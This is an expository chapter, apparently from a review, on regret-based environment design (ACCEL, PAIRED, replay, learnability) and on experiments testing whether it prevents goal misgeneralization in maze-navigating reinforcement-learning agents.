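Random search gets harder as the space of levels grows, and it doesn't build on what it has already found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). After the agent practises on a level, the program makes a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing a wall, and adds the copy to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the paper's maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and built complex mazes through many small edits.

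ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly, so the neighbours of a high-regret level are likely to have high regret too. This assumption is only partly true for the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, the mouse ignores it whether or not a nearby wall moves, so editing the walls produces many more revealing mazes. But if the cheese starts in the corner, the mouse's regret is zero. Moving the cheese one square off the mouse's route can then raise regret to about 0.9, and small edits to the walls don't reveal this jump.

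The choice of edits therefore matters a great deal. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used edits that never turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one, or the reverse. With these edits, their version of ACCEL can make more distinguishing mazes once it has one, but it has to get the first from the training distribution, as Robust Prioritized Level Replay does. They also tested edits that could create distinguishing mazes from non-distinguishing ones.

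### What an equilibrium guarantees

All three algorithms approximate the game between agent and adversary described earlier. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the agent's policy π and the adversary's level distribution Λ are at such a point, and compare π with any other policy π′:

$$\max_{\Lambda'} G(\pi';\Lambda')\;\ge\;G(\pi';\Lambda)\;\ge\;G(\pi;\Lambda)\;=\;\max_{\Lambda'} G(\pi;\Lambda').$$

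The first step holds because the worst distribution for π′ is at least as bad as Λ. The second holds because π is the agent's best response to Λ, so no other policy has less regret under Λ. The last holds because Λ is the adversary's best response to π. Every other policy therefore has worst-case regret at least as large as π's, which makes π a minimax-regret policy.

The agent can train on reward without observing its regret, because on any fixed set of levels the policy that collects the most reward also has the least regret.

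PAIRED needs one more assumption because its adversary consists of two networks, the generator and the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues prove the guarantee for an equilibrium in which these two could not do better even by changing their strategies together. Without that condition, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which means little if the antagonist performs badly.

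The mouse example shows how this can fail. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both always walk to the corner and stay there, and the generator always puts the cheese in the corner. If only the generator changes and moves the cheese, both agents miss it and the gap stays at zero. If only the antagonist changes and learns to seek the cheese, it gains nothing, because the cheese is still in the corner. The protagonist already has the best possible return. No network can improve by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist has the wrong goal. The generator and the antagonist could create a gap of 0.91 if the generator moved the cheese and the antagonist learned to seek it, but separate updates may never produce both changes.

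### Why training may not reach one

The theorems describe the equilibrium but don't show that training reaches it. Jiang and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of convergence. In their PAIRED runs, the generator's reward oscillated, falling as the protagonist adapted to the current mazes and rising when the generator found a new weakness.

Once the mouse goes to the cheese in every maze, its regret is zero in all of them, so the adversary can no longer use regret to choose between mazes. The revealing mazes can then drop out of the buffer. If the mouse later starts going to the corner again, the program has to find those mazes again.

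The search is also imperfect. A finite buffer holds only levels the program has come across, their scores may be out of date, and the regret estimates may be wrong. If the estimate is never off by more than *e*, the level with the highest estimate has a true regret within 2*e* of the maximum, since the program might overestimate that level's regret by *e* and underestimate the maximum by *e*. This shortfall counts towards the adversary's margin δ in the earlier bound of ε + δ, so a small error does little harm, but an error of 0.9 leaves almost no guarantee.

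### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

PAIRED uses the antagonist's performance to estimate the best possible return. The replay algorithms have no second agent, so they need other formulas. Two of these use a value function *V*(*s*), a network trained alongside the policy to predict the return the agent will collect from state *s* onwards.

Positive value loss measures how much better a run went than the value function predicted. At each step *k*, the prediction error is

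$$d_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k),$$

where *r*ₖ is the reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. From each step *t* onwards, the program adds up these errors, giving later ones less weight:

$$A_t = d_t + \gamma\lambda\,d_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,d_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. With λ = 1, *A*ₜ is simply the return the agent collected from step *t* onwards minus the return that the value function predicted there. The score for a run of *T* steps is the average of these sums, with any step where the agent did worse than predicted counted as zero:

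$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(0,\,A_t).$$

Jiang and colleagues note that this estimate of regret is heavily biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves. If the mouse walks to an empty corner and the value function wrongly predicts a reward, the score is zero, even though the mouse's true regret may be 0.91.

Maximum Monte Carlo, which Jiang and colleagues propose as a less biased alternative, replaces the latest outcome with the highest return the agent has ever had in that level, *R*ₘₐₓ:

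$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\bigr).$$

One lucky success now keeps a level's score high even after the agent stops succeeding. But the formula still relies on the value function to predict the agent's current performance, so if that prediction is too optimistic, a level the agent fails can score too low.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure current performance directly instead. Their max-latest estimator is similar to Maximum Monte Carlo:

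$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

The first term is the highest return that any run has achieved in level θ during training, and the second is the current policy's average return in that level. Their oracle-latest estimator replaces the first term with the exact best return:

$$\hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

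One regret estimator calculates the exact best return with a graph search. In a simple maze, it finds the shortest path to the cheese and discounts the reward by the path's length. Most tasks have no such shortcut, so this estimator serves to simulate a better one than is currently available in practice.

| Estimator | Used for the best possible return | Used for the agent's own return |
|---|---|---|
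| PAIRED | Antagonist's best run | Protagonist's average return |
| Positive value loss | Return in the latest run | Value function's prediction |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | Highest return so far in the level | Value function's prediction |
| Max-latest | Highest return so far in the level | Average return of the current policy |
| Oracle-latest | Exact best return | Average return of the current policy |

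### One maze, two estimates

This example uses the familiar maze with the cheese ten moves from the mouse and off the mouse's route to the corner, so the best possible return is 0.91. The program runs the mouse four times whenever it scores the maze. The table shows how the two estimates change with the mouse's behaviour.

| What happens in the latest four runs | Highest return so far | Latest average | Max-latest | Oracle-latest |
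|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four go to the corner; the mouse has never reached the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| One run reaches the cheese by accident after 30 moves | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| All four go to the corner again | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| All four reach the cheese in 12 moves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.02 |
| All four reach the cheese in ten moves | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

Max-latest never exceeds oracle-latest here, because no run can beat the best possible return in a maze without random events. In the fourth row it misses the two wasted moves, which hardly matters. In the first row it misses all of the regret. The mouse has never reached the cheese, so no past run shows that it can, and the maze gets the same score as one where the cheese is walled off.

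A single accidental success fixes this. After the second row, the program's records show that a return of at least 0.75 is possible, so max-latest gives the maze a high score when the mouse goes back to ignoring the cheese. The corner-seeking mouse is therefore most likely to go undetected in mazes where it almost never touches the cheese by chance.

The buffer has limited space, so the program may also discard these mazes in favor of ordinary ones. Suppose it draws an ordinary maze with the cheese in the corner, ten moves away, and the mouse reaches it in three runs out of four but gets lost in the other. The mouse's average return is 0.69, so max-latest gives this maze a score of 0.23. The revealing maze in the first row, where the mouse ignores the cheese every time, scores 0. The program therefore keeps the ordinary maze and discards the one that would have taught the mouse to look for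 the cheese. Oracle-latest ranks them correctly, giving the ordinary maze 0.23 and the revealing maze 0.91.

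## Maze experiments that compare the two kinds of training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training on simulated mice in small mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each trained mouse only on distinguishing levels. With domain randomization, the mouse learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 1% of training in one environment and about 10% in the other two. Most of the regret-based methods taught the intended goal with a smaller share, and the strongest needed only one level in 100,000.

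### Three environments

All three environments use a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. The mouse moves one square at a time, and a run lasts at most 128 moves. The agent sees the whole grid, as the theorems assume.

| Environment | What pays 1 point | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
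| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In the first environment, a mouse that visits the corner can still fetch the cheese afterwards. In the second, touching either the cheese or the dish ends the run, so a mouse that goes to the dish can't get the cheese. In keys and chests, gathering every key is close to the right plan when there are only three keys, but it wastes most of the effort when there are ten keys and only three chests to open.

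All three environments are adapted from ones by Langosco and colleagues. In their version of the second, agents trained in mazes with a yellow diamond and then chose between a red diamond and a yellow line. The researchers intended the shape to be the goal, but the agents tended to go for the yellow line.

The labels "ordinary" and "distinguishing" are approximate. When the cheese can be anywhere, walls cut the mouse off from it in about 7% of mazes, and the mouse can't learn anything about its goal from those mazes. The true share of distinguishing levels is therefore slightly lower than the stated α. Keys and chests fits the theory least well, because the best order for collecting things depends on the exact layout.

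### Training and testing

For each environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one program that generates ordinary levels and another that generates distinguishing levels. The training distribution draws from the second program with probability α. They tested α from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% as baselines.

The experiments compared five methods: domain randomization, plus Robust Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, each with the max-latest and the oracle-latest regret estimator. All five used the same type of neural network and the same learning rule. Each agent trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in keys and chests. Because results vary with the random seed, each combination of settings had 8 runs for cheese in the corner, 3 for cheese on a dish and 5 for keys and chests.

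Each agent's score was its average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing program, so β is close to 1. The discount factor was 0.999, which penalizes delay much less than the 0.99 in the earlier examples. Reaching the cheese on the last possible move still gives a return of about 0.88. In the cheese environments, the score is therefore close to the fraction of runs in which the mouse gets the cheese. The score can't reach 1 because some test mazes are unsolvable, so the best to expect is the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels (α = 1).

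The light discount also means these experiments hardly penalize some milder ways of pursuing the proxy. A mouse that visits the corner and then gets the cheese twenty moves late loses about 0.02 instead of the 0.17 calculated earlier. The score mainly reflects whether the mouse gets the cheese at all.

The smaller values of α provide little experience with distinguishing mazes. Each training cycle runs 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps. If each copy has its own maze, domain randomization draws one new maze per 128 steps, or about 1.6 million in a run of 200 million steps. Robust Prioritized Level Replay draws twice as many, because it runs two cycles of new levels for every cycle of practice. The next table gives the approximate number of distinguishing mazes that each method draws in such a run.

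| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Domain randomization and ACCEL | Robust Prioritized Level Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 310 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| 10% | 160,000 | 310,000 |

These are fresh draws only, before any replay or editing.

### How rare is too rare

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests mazes when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training. In the cheese-on-a-dish maze, they learned the intended goal when these levels made up about 1% or more.

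The 10% threshold is surprisingly high. At a share of 1%, the mouse met about 16,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner. But each batch of 256 mazes contained only two or three of these, and ignoring the cheese in all of them would lower the mouse's average return by less than 0.01. Theorem 1 shows only that training could stop at such a policy, and in this experiment it did, after 200 million steps.

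Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization in CoinRun improved greatly when 2% of training levels were revealing. In these mazes, 2% would have been enough in only one of the three environments, so the CoinRun figure is not a general rule.

The regret-based methods usually prevented misgeneralization at much smaller shares of distinguishing mazes. In cheese in the corner, all four did so at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator prevented misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. At the smallest of these shares, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a 200-million-step run, and the first would have appeared, on average, about 6% of the way through.

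Most tasks have no oracle, so the methods that use max-latest better show what a developer could do today, and they were weaker. Robust Prioritized Level Replay with max-latest was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. In keys and chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization because its regret estimates were misleading.

Every method failed at α = 0, where the regret-based algorithms had no distinguishing levels to replay or copy.

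### What the adversary chose

These results should arise because the adversary gives the mouse more practice on distinguishing levels. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted the share of distinguishing levels among those the adversary selected, averaged over all of training, against α. Under domain randomization, the share of distinguishing levels in training equals α. The adversary's share was above α for every regret-based method in every environment, except for the methods that used max-latest in keys and chests.

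The adversary's share fell as α fell, whereas a perfect adversary's choices wouldn't depend on the training distribution. The size of the buffer, which holds 4,096 levels, helps explain this. At α = 0.001%, Robust Prioritized Level Replay draws about 31 distinguishing mazes in the whole run, so even if it kept every one, they would fill less than 1% of the buffer. At 0.01% they could fill about 8%, and at 0.1% about three quarters. Replay favours the levels with the highest regret, so the mouse can practise on these mazes more often than their share of the buffer suggests, but there are few of them.

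ACCEL can get around this limit by making altered copies of mazes. In the main experiments, each copy differed from the original by 12 random changes, none of which moved the cheese, so ACCEL could turn a few distinguishing mazes into a large and varied set.

An average over the whole run probably understates how strongly the adversary favoured these levels before the mouse learned to go to the cheese, because it also includes the time afterwards.

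### Whether the failing mice had the wrong goal

A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the mouse got lost. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two further checks on the trained agents. They first measured performance on ordinary levels and found high returns for every method and training distribution except in keys and chests at α = 1, where the agents had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

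They then scored the agents on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal instead of the intended one, which they had never done in training. In cheese in the corner, the mouse scored for its first visit to the corner, and in cheese on a dish, it scored for collecting the dish. Reaching the cheese ends the run in both environments, so a mouse that goes straight there usually collects no proxy reward. The two scores should therefore move in opposite directions when the mouse switches goals, and they did. Where domain randomization had a low return on the intended goal, it had a high proxy return.

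The keys and chests environment has no equally clear proxy score, because keys are useful up to a point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has at most three chests that the mouse can open, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has some it cannot use.

These checks are good evidence that the failures were goal misgeneralization in the behavioural sense that Langosco and colleagues introduced. The mice could still navigate unfamiliar mazes and used that ability to reach the corner or the dish.

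### Whether extra computing explains the difference

The comparison gives the regret-based methods an advantage. All five methods learned from the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones also ran the agent on new or edited levels just to score them. They averaged two scoring cycles for each learning cycle, so a run with 200 million learning steps simulated about 600 million steps in total. Training them took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

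Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether domain randomization would catch up if it had the same resources. They used cheese on a dish, the environment where domain randomization had done best. They trained the regret-based methods for up to 500 million steps and domain randomization for up to 1,500 million. That is two and a half times as many steps as a standard regret-based run simulates in total, and would take about five hours at the speed of the shorter runs.

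At α = 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best average return and so reduce the tolerance ε. Longer training helped less as α fell below 0.1%. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the regret-based methods are both more efficient and "qualitatively more effective" in this environment. The first claim is well supported. The second is harder to establish from these runs, because even the longest contained few distinguishing levels when α was low. At α = 0.01%, a run of 1,500 million steps includes about 1,200 of them. At α = 0.1%, domain randomization had met about 1,600 after 200 million steps and was still failing. Perhaps it needs more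 distinguishing levels than it had met in either case.

The distinction may not matter much to a developer. Domain randomization would need 5 billion steps to generate as many distinguishing levels when they appear 0.01% of the time as it does in 500 million steps when they appear 0.1% of the time. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the rarity of these levels, and in a real task nobody knows how rare they are.

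### How much the setup favours the proxy

The Cheese on a dish environment represents the dish in an artificial way that affects the result. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each marking where one kind of thing is. The walls, the mouse and the cheese have one channel each, while the dish has six identical ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to bias the network towards the dish, which is otherwise interchangeable with the cheese, so that misgeneralization would be easier to see.

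Another experiment varied the number of dish channels between 1 and 24, with α between 0.03% and 1%. With a single channel, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. As the number of channels rose, domain randomization became much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish. The regret-based methods did about equally well for every number of channels, and their adversaries raised the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount each time.

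The advantage of regret-based training in this environment depends on how strongly the network's inductive bias favors the proxy. When the proxy is no easier to learn than the intended goal, ordinary training may be good enough. The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to particular mazes and networks, and could change if the same maze were presented slightly differently. This is expected, since Theorem 1 does not account for inductive bias.

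The stability of the regret-based methods is more interesting than their average advantage, because developers rarely know which features their network will find easiest to learn. In these tests, when few training mazes were revealing, domain randomization needed a favourable bias to succeed, but the regret-based methods didn't.

Inductive bias can also vary from one run to the next. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the diamond-and-line maze and tested on more than 10 million episodes. The agents seemed to prefer colour because they detected the object through one colour channel, and which channel they used was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change what an agent preferred, and some of the unusual preferences appeared in only about one agent in 500.

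The maze experiments used between three and eight runs per combination, and even eight runs have less than a 2% chance of including an outlier that rare. The experiments therefore support claims about how a method usually turns out, which are weaker than Theorem 2's guarantee that every policy that meets the tolerance is safe.

### Blind spots

An average over 256 levels may not reveal that the mouse consistently fails in a few places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for such failures in the cheese-in-the-corner environment. For each method and each value of α, they took the agent from the first of the eight runs and tested it in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. They coloured each square according to the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

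The maps show that the mouse generally goes to the cheese on more of the squares with more advanced methods or a larger α. But some maps have blind spots, which are cheese positions where the mouse still does badly.

A limit on average regret allows these clustered mistakes, because a mouse that always ignores the cheese on five of the 122 squares loses only about 4% of its average return.

Blind spots also show that regret-based training did not always reach its objective. When the cheese is on a square that the mouse can reach but always ignores, the mouse's regret is close to 1, so any policy with a blind spot is far from the minimax optimum. A perfect adversary would have kept putting the cheese there until the mouse learned to reach it. The maps come from one maze layout and one agent for each combination, so they are not enough to tell how common blind spots are.

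### Revealing mazes that stay near the corner

In the main experiments, distinguishing levels could have the cheese anywhere, so training contained rare examples of nearly everything in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran a harder version of cheese in the corner, in which distinguishing training levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner. They varied the width of this region, but the test still placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. They used values of α from 0.03% to 1%, and max-latest for the regret-based methods.

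Domain randomization scored poorly at every region width, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the region, because the method had already failed at these shares of distinguishing levels when the cheese could be anywhere. The regret-based methods again raised the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

Theorem 2 does not cover those successes. With Robust Prioritized Level Replay or ACCEL's standard edits, the mouse never trained with the cheese outside the region. Any success with the cheese outside it depended on how the network generalized from cheese near the corner to cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues had seen the same kind of generalization when they varied the cheese's position within a region in every training maze, but only when the region was quite large.

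The evidence is thin because Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained only one agent per combination for three of the four values of α, and three per combination for the fourth. The experiment suggests that more practice on a narrow set of distinguishing levels can sometimes teach agents something that applies beyond those levels, but it cannot show when this will happen.

### Why minimizing the score itself doesn't work

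A simpler adversary would look for the levels where the agent scores lowest, without estimating the best possible return. This corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that maximin can still lead to goal misgeneralization, and their experiments confirm that it does badly in practice, even though it seems to suit the problem because a corner-seeking mouse scores 0 in distinguishing mazes.

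Let *m* be the highest return that any policy can guarantee in every level. A policy is optimal for the maximin objective if it scores at least *m* everywhere, and it gains nothing by scoring more. In each level θ, the objective therefore tolerates any achievable return down to

$$c(\theta, m) = \min\{V(\pi;\theta) : V(\pi;\theta) \ge m\}.$$

By the theorem, some maximin-optimal policy earns exactly this minimum, averaged over the deployment levels. One such policy does as well as possible in the levels the adversary would choose and as badly as the objective allows in all the others.

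The maximin objective becomes useless if even one maze has walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score above 0 in that maze, so *m* is 0. Every policy scores at least 0 in every maze, so every policy is optimal, including the one that heads for the corner and the one that stands still. Theorem 1 relies on imperfect training to show that a corner-seeking mouse can result, but under maximin this can happen even when training is perfect.

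If every maze were solvable, the objective would work much better in this environment. Even the slowest successful run has a return of about 0.88, so *m* would be at least that high, and an optimal mouse would have to reach the cheese in nearly nine out of ten attempts in every maze. But to remove the unsolvable mazes, a program has to identify where the best possible return is zero, which is part of what a regret estimator has to work out anyway.

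Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept Robust Prioritized Level Replay and two versions of ACCEL but scored each level by the negative of the agent's average return, so that the buffer kept the levels where the agent's return was lowest. They trained agents in cheese in the corner and in keys and chests. The agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels, so they had learned neither the basic skills nor the goal.

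The contents of the buffers suggest why. In cheese in the corner, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels in the buffer for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes drawn at random and about 7% of distinguishing ones, where the cheese is harder to wall off because it is usually not in a corner. The share in the buffer fell to around 50% as α rose. (The paper gives this figure for α = 0, but the trend it describes runs towards α = 1.) Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents mostly practised in levels where they never received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. The regret-based methods quickly dropped unsolvable mazes from their buffers.

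## Where the search or the regret estimate fails

Adversaries that select for high regret avoid filling their buffers with impossible mazes, but they can still miss the revealing ones. In the maze experiments, they sometimes failed to find these mazes and sometimes found them without detecting that the mouse did badly in them. Better level generation can fix the first failure, while the second needs better estimates of regret.

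### Too few revealing mazes to replay

Robust Prioritized Level Replay can replay only mazes it has already drawn. At the smallest positive share of distinguishing mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested (α = 0.001%), it draws only about 31 of them among the 3.1 million mazes in a training run of 200 million steps, and the mouse can reach the cheese in about 29 of those. A failed attempt lasts 128 steps, as long as the whole search cycle, so a mouse that ignores the cheese gets about one attempt at each new maze. The max-latest estimator gives a maze that the mouse has never solved a score of zero, so the program may not keep it over thousands of others. If the mouse touched the cheese by accident in one such maze out of ten, at most about three of the 29 would get a useful score on the first attempt.

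The number of distinguishing mazes found also falls in proportion to α. If one maze in ten million were distinguishing, about three in four runs would never draw one.

### What editing can add

ACCEL, which also makes altered copies of the mazes the mouse has practised on, can get past this limit with the right kind of edits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions that each make 12 small changes per copy but differ in whether a change can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

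- The identity version, which they used in their main experiments, changes only the walls and the mouse's starting square.
- The constant version makes 11 such changes and then one that places the cheese afresh. It goes to a random square with probability α, and to the corner otherwise.
- The binomial version makes each of its 12 changes a fresh placement of this kind with probability 1/12.
- The unrestricted version makes 11 ordinary changes and then always moves the cheese to a random square.

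The next table gives the chance, calculated from the definitions, that a copy has the cheese away from the corner when α is 0.1%. In the binomial version, about 35% of copies receive no fresh placement, because (11/12)¹² is about 0.35.

| Version of ACCEL | Copy of a distinguishing maze | Copy of an ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 0% |
| Constant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Binomial | 35% | 0.06% |
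| Unrestricted | about 99% | about 99% |

The constant version gains almost nothing from finding a distinguishing maze, because nearly every edited copy has the cheese back in the corner. At α = 0.001%, it would draw about 16 distinguishing mazes and make about 16 more by editing, the same total as Robust Prioritized Level Replay. The identity version can instead turn one distinguishing maze into many related ones. As expected, the constant version did worse than the identity version in the experiments, and the binomial version came in between.

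The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes at every α, including α = 0, with both the max-latest and oracle-latest estimators. It succeeds where the others fail because its supply of these mazes doesn't depend on the training distribution. In a run of 200 million steps, it makes about 1.5 million copies with the cheese away from the corner, even if the training distribution contains none.

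This is the closest the experiments come to the adversary in Theorem 2, which can pick any level in the space regardless of the training distribution. It also shows how much the results depend on the designer's choice of edits. A designer who can write a program that moves the cheese anywhere could train with domain randomization on those mazes, which is the α = 1 baseline. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also treat the unrestricted version as a baseline, and expected it to perform about as well as training at α = 1. An edit that scrambles everything in the maze would also work, as long as the designer has allowed the cheese's position to vary.

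### Why sampled regret failed in keys and chests

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret with the max-latest estimator, but it performed well at every positive α when it used the exact best return. The search was the same in both cases, so the regret estimate must have caused the difference.

The regret estimate uses the highest return so far as the best possible return. This works fairly well in an ordinary level, which has 3 keys and 10 chests. The mouse can open at most 3 chests, and with so many around, a wandering mouse with a key soon runs into one. A distinguishing level has 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the mouse has to find every chest to get the full return, which it rarely does by chance. The highest return so far is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low as well.

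Suppose that, in an ordinary level, the mouse has opened three chests in its best run and opens two on average. Ignoring the small discount, its true regret and estimated regret are both 1. In a distinguishing level, it has never opened more than one chest and averages half a chest. Its true regret there is about 2.5, but the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore picks the ordinary level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage here, because its search followed the misleading estimates even further than Robust Prioritized Level Replay did. Identity edits never change the number of keys or chests, so each copy of an overrated ordinary level is another ordinary level. The binomial version did just as badly with max-latest in this environment, since a modest increase in the supply of revealing levels doesn't help if the program gives them low scores.

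The exact estimator avoids the problem but requires detailed knowledge of the task. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests or the reverse, there are 21,600 ways to order three keys and three chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program computes the shortest paths between all the objects, adds up the discounted reward for each sequence, and keeps the highest total. A developer who could do this for a real task would already have a nearly complete solution and could train the agent to imitate it. For tasks without such a calculation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does, or using the predictions of a value function.

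### What the common estimators measured

Researchers already had reasons to doubt the usual regret estimates. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined positive value loss and Maximum Monte Carlo, the two estimators most replay methods used.

The test used JaxNav, a simulated navigation task in which a robot with a laser range finder has to reach a target without hitting anything. Rutherford and colleagues ran their best agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay on random levels. They then picked 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0% to 100%, and compared each level's score with how often the agent solved it.

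Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the success rate but not with whether the agent had something left to learn. Positive value loss correlated weakly with whether the agent could still learn, but it was so noisy that the program often prioritized levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the value function both estimators use, because an agent that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its own return well.

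Their summary of this result, that the estimators track success rate instead of regret, claims slightly more than the experiment showed, because true regret can't be computed in JaxNav and the experiment compared the scores with success rates. They found that regret worked well for choosing levels in environments simple enough to compute it. This agrees with the gap between the sampled and exact estimators in keys and chests, though the weakness there was in the estimate of the best possible return, since max-latest uses no value function.

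### Choosing levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed to stop estimating regret. If an agent solves a level with probability *p*, they score the level by its learnability,

$$p\,(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance that a run contains a success to learn from, and the second is how much room for improvement remains. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and it is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves.

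Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, draws 5,000 random levels under its default settings, runs the agent on each for 2,000 steps, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 training updates, half of each batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. It then builds a new set of high-scoring levels from scratch. They report that it beat domain randomization, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL in four sets of environments, including the maze tasks common in this field.

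For goal misgeneralization, though, learnability can rank levels in an unhelpful order. The table below assumes that reaching the cheese gives a return of 1 and that max-latest is computed from enough runs to include any successes.

| Maze | Runs that reach the cheese | True regret | Max-latest | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese away from the corner, never reached | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese away from the corner, reached by accident | 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
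| Cheese in the corner, usually reached | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Cheese walled off | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither practical score picks out the first maze. Once the mouse has reached the cheese by accident, max-latest ranks the second maze far above the ordinary third maze, but learnability ranks the ordinary maze higher until the mouse solves ordinary mazes more than 98% of the time. Training may therefore reach the revealing mazes late, or never if the buffer is full of mazes that the mouse finds moderately hard.

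Sampling For Learnability also keeps the levels it finds for less time than the replay methods do. When α is 0.001%, each search of 5,000 levels has about a 5% chance of including a distinguishing maze, and the program discards whatever it finds at the next rebuild.

Choosing levels by learnability also gives up the minimax-regret guarantee. Consider a mouse that always walks to the corner. In any given maze it reaches the cheese either always or never, so its learnability is zero in every maze. An adversary that maximizes learnability then gains nothing by switching mazes, and can keep presenting ones with the cheese in the corner, where the mouse already does as well as possible. Training can therefore settle there with the wrong goal. This could not happen if the adversary maximized true regret, because it would gain by moving the cheese. In practice, the mouse makes some random moves,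 so its learnability would rarely be exactly zero, but it could be very small.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability-based training in the context of goal misgeneralization. They thought it might help to the extent that it leads the agent to practise on distinguishing levels. The level-selection papers by Rutherford and colleagues and by the three groups discussed below don't settle this, because they measure how often agents solve levels or how much reward they collect, and none of their main experiments sets a proxy goal against the intended one.

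Rutherford and colleagues introduced a better way to look for rare failures. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and pick the levels where it does worst. They then run it again on those levels, so that a level doesn't count as bad just because the agent was unlucky. The score is the average success rate on this worst group. This test would expose failures that an overall average hides, but only on levels that it draws. If one level in 100,000 is revealing, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

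### Newer estimates of regret

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the regret estimate instead of replacing it. Regret includes errors in predicting the next state as well as errors in estimating a state's value. The method therefore trains a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and adds its average error to positive value loss. Levels score higher when the network predicts their dynamics poorly. The method also raises the score of levels when training on them seems to make other levels easier, a quantity called co-learnability.

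On 12 unfamiliar test mazes, agents trained with the full TRACED method for 10,000 updates solved 70% on average, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. Cho and colleagues report that TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than its rivals did after 20,000, and training took about 14 hours, against 27 for ACCEL's longer run. The advantage disappeared in the largest mazes, of 100 by 100 squares, where TRACED agents solved 10% and ACCEL agents, trained for twice as many updates, solved 12%. Results in these mazes varied widely between runs.

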